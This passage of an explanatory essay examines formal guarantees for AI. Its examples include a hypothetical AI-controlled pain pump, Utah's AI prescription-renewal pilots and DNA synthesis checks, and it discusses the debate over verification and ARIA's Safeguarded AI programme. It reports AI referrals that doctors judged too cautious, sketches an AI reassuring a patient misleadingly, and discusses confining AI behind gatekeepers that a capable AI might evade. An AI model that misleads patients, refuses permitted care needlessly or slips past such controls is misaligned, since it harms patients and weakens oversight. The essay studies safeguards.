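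The conversation needs particular care because it can cause harm without changing the dose, which the dose cap does nothing to prevent. Suppose the patient says that she feels strangely sleepy, and the AI replies that this is normal after an operation. That may be true in general, but she may be in danger and decide not to call anyone. The hospital can reduce the danger by giving her a call button that does not go through the AI and preventing the AI from cancelling alarms.

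It could go further and limit the AI to 40 messages that doctors have approved. That would make the conversation a bounded action set, and the checker could guarantee that no other message appears. But an approved message can still mislead at the wrong moment. "Some sleepiness is normal" might be good advice an hour after surgery but dangerous after ten doses.

### Utah's list of permitted renewals

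Medicine already has an AI system with a bounded action set. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced a trial in which an AI system made by Doctronic helps renew prescriptions for chronic conditions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The system can renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, it cannot issue new prescriptions, handle controlled or addictive substances, or change a treatment plan.

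*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that the list contained 190 medicines and excluded injections and drugs for pain or ADHD. If each medicine can be renewed for any of the three periods, the system can make 570 different renewals or refer the patient to a doctor. An ordinary program can check whether a request is on this list and whether an earlier prescription exists, but it can't as easily check whether the medicine still suits the patient.

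Figures from the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported, show the difference. For every 1,000 requests, they imply the following:

| AI's recommendation | Reviewing doctor agreed | Reviewing doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65, because the doctor wanted more information |
| Refer to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87, because the referral was too cautious |

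The 65 renewals were not necessarily harmful. An earlier update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, based on Doctronic's own analysis, rated the known disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. But a doctor might not yet approve a renewal even if it is on the permitted list.

A doctor currently catches those cases. In October 2026, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. If the trial enters its second phase, doctors will review the decisions afterwards, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). Doctors could then detect a bad renewal but could no longer block it.

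The evidence for such a change would have to be strong. Becker's Hospital Review described an early plan to have doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine before the AI acted alone. Even if the doctors found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it. The board asked the state to suspend the trial because it considers a renewal a clinical decision, in which someone must check for side effects and new drug interactions. The state refused and said a doctor was reviewing every decision. That answer is reasonable for the first phase, but it does not support moving to the second. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the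 state later removed two drugs from the list.

Utah has since approved other trials with different limits. A system from August AI can refill existing prescriptions but cannot change the dose, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). One from Nolla Health can start a treatment, but only from a list of eight acne medicines applied to the skin. Nolla's chief executive argues that these carry little risk because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. If he is right, even a badly chosen prescription would usually do limited harm, so restricting an AI to a list of mild actions provides some protection even if nobody can verify its choices.

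HealthDay reports that supervision of Nolla's system will decrease in stages. A doctor checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, and those for the next 400 in a weekly review. After that, a doctor checks at least 10 per cent of prescriptions once a month. If the system writes 200 prescriptions a month and one in 100 is wrong, a random check of 20 has only about an 18 per cent chance of including a wrong one.

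The talking pain pump would fall outside the limits on Doctronic's system, because it changes doses and delivers an opioid. Utah's trials are a precedent for limiting a medical AI to a short list of actions, but not for letting it control such a pump. The lists can grow. TechTarget cites a warning from Michelle Mello of Stanford about "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a system after its approval and the changes get less scrutiny than the original system did. Any guarantee based on a list should state who can add to it and what evidence they need.

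### The dispute over how far guarantees can reach

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs will not give strong protection against the gravest AI threats. As *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reports his case, it includes these objections:

- *Proofs apply to models.* Engineers verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. They did not prove that it would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.
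- *Models need data.* To predict an outcome, engineers need detailed information about the starting state of the relevant part of the world, and they often cannot get it.
- *The worst threats are the hardest to model.* If nobody can prove that a chatbot will never misinform its users, a proof against loss of control over advanced AI is even less likely.
- *A proof may not match the machine.* A buyer cannot easily confirm that the circuits in a device are the ones described in its proof.

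The defence repeats Dalrymple and colleagues' reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. For example, a prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without giving the actual temperature, and the proof may need only that upper limit. The model also doesn't need complete data at the start, because it can allow for every starting state within a range.

According to the defence, a guarantee also need not rule out every failure. It might state that a component has at most a 1 per cent chance of overheating. To match a proof to a machine, the defence suggests using tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic checks that identify the verified system.

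These replies work well when someone can justify the upper limit. The heater in the tank has a maximum power, so physics limits how fast it can warm the liquid. No comparable law limits how much a chatbot can change someone's beliefs. A cautious model would have to allow almost any reaction, so almost no conversation could pass a safety check. Dickson's argument is therefore stronger for harms that depend on what people think and do than for harms from machines whose physical effects have known limits.

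The defence's answer to the claim about the gravest threats is that engineers can verify the software that runs power grids, water supplies and other targets an advanced AI might attack, even if they cannot prove that the AI itself is harmless. They can also confine the AI so that it affects the world only through checked outputs. Together, these measures could prevent serious damage without a model of human society.

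The defence is also limited to systems that are dangerous enough to need confinement but unable to discover and exploit new physical principles. A more capable AI might find an effect that the world model leaves out, and the guarantee would then fail even if the proof were correct. The approach is not meant to give the AI good goals, so people would still need other methods for tasks that require direct contact with users.

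### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Machines that make DNA to order are one of the main examples in this dispute. Dickson does not expect anyone to build one that is provably safe. Proving that a piece of DNA "could never cause harm" would require complete models of how it might affect living things and what people might do with it, and scientists cannot supply either.

A narrower requirement is that the machine makes only sequences that are on an approved list and carry a valid digital signature from the body that approved them. This is easy to state, and a program can check both conditions and refuse any order that fails either. The program needs no biological model, because experts judge each sequence when they add it to the list.

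The resulting guarantee is that this machine makes only approved sequences. The experts may still approve something dangerous by mistake, and someone may misuse a harmless-looking product. The rule also doesn't cover machines that lack the check. A government that wanted to control all synthesis would need to regulate those machines too, which is a problem of complete mediation across a whole industry.

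Checking orders against an approved list can delay legitimate research. Suppose a laboratory orders 100 sequences for a new vaccine and 15 are not on the list. If reviewing those 15 takes four weeks, the whole experiment may have to wait. The defence of guaranteed safe AI proposes a broader biological test that could clear new sequences automatically, but concedes that it would also reject some helpful gene therapies. It describes the larger system around this test as beyond current capabilities. The approved list is less ambitious, but engineers could build the check with existing software methods.

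### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Since mid-2024, the British research agency ARIA has been funding an attempt to extend guarantees to more domains. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme will end in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings behind a "gatekeeper" that checked its outputs, and to build international support for making such gatekeepers a condition of deployment.

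The programme changed direction after AI advanced faster than its leaders expected. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The programme cancelled its machine-learning strand and moved that strand's £18 million to software tools that should help many AI agents write mathematical models, specifications and proofs, while people inspect the parts on which the guarantees depend.

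The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announced that the programme had cancelled a planned second funding round for applications that control physical systems, although existing projects would run to completion. One of these projects studies medicine supply chains, and its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in them. Through a rolling call, ARIA now funds teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build.

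Ammann cites an earlier American project as evidence that this can work. Its verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board. But verification took a lot of human work, and the amount grew quickly with the size of the software. The programme is betting that AI can now do most of it.

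Its list of possible later applications is much wider:

- *Physical control:* medical devices, car electronics, industrial processes and water treatment.
- *Planning:* energy grids, transport, telecommunications and supply chains.
- *Scientific models:* weather, epidemics and clinical trials.

For some physical systems, the plan describes the same combination of main controller, monitor and backup as in the tank example. For some scientific models, the expected check is whether the parts are consistent with one another, not whether the predictions are correct. This is a weaker claim, because a climate model can be consistent and still be wrong about rainfall.

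ARIA says the programme moved to cybersecurity because AI is progressing quickly and better cyber defence is urgent, not because attempts at physical guarantees failed. The move therefore does not prove Dickson right about physical systems, but it does mean the programme will produce less evidence about them than it first planned. Software also has more of the features that make a domain suitable for guarantees, since its actions are exact and engineers can inspect the whole program.

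People will still have to choose the specifications as proof tools improve. Ammann recognises that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind them. The programme therefore also funds research on how people can review these and how affected groups can agree on acceptable risks. AI might soon prove in seconds that the pain pump stays within its hourly cap, but the hospital would still have to justify setting that cap at 5 mg.

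### What the line costs

A conservative rule makes the system less useful. In the pain pump, the limit of 20 mg in the body assumes that the patient clears half the drug in six hours, a slow rate chosen to protect patients with poor kidneys. A patient who clears half in two hours will have only about 12 mg in her body when the checker first starts refusing doses. If she then receives 2.3 mg an hour, the amount will fall to less than 7 mg, a third of what the rule was meant to allow, and she may be in pain.

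The hospital could test how fast each patient clears the drug and set the assumption accordingly. That would recover some of the lost relief, but the guarantee would then depend on the test. In Utah, doctors found 87 referrals in every 1,000 requests too cautious, and those referrals took up patients' time. The state's AI office called such caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. That makes sense when the usual harm is a delay, but it would be a poor policy for a machine that had to act within seconds.

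A guarantee on one part of a system can also lead people to trust the whole system. Suppose that, among 10,000 patients with talking pain pumps, 12 would be harmed by doses above the cap and 8 by misleading reassurance. A verified cap prevents the 12 overdoses. But if nurses see the word "verified" and visit less often, harm from the conversation might rise from 8 cases to 24. The hospital would then have 24 injured patients instead of 20, even though the proof was correct.

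Companies can encourage this mistake by making broad claims. Becker's Hospital Review repeats a Doctronic founder's remark that the company's AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The company had told regulators that its system matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases, which the company itself had reviewed. Urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions, and agreement with doctors does not measure how often patients come to harm. The limits on what the system can prescribe do not support the founder's claim either, because they do not ensure that it judges each patient well.

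To reduce misplaced trust, the hospital should claim only what the proof covers, as with the guarantee about fares. It should put a notice on the pump stating that nobody has verified the AI's advice and that nurses still have to check the patient's breathing. The hospital should also measure whether nurses visit less often after the pump arrives, and use the time saved on dose checks to review conversations and examine patients.
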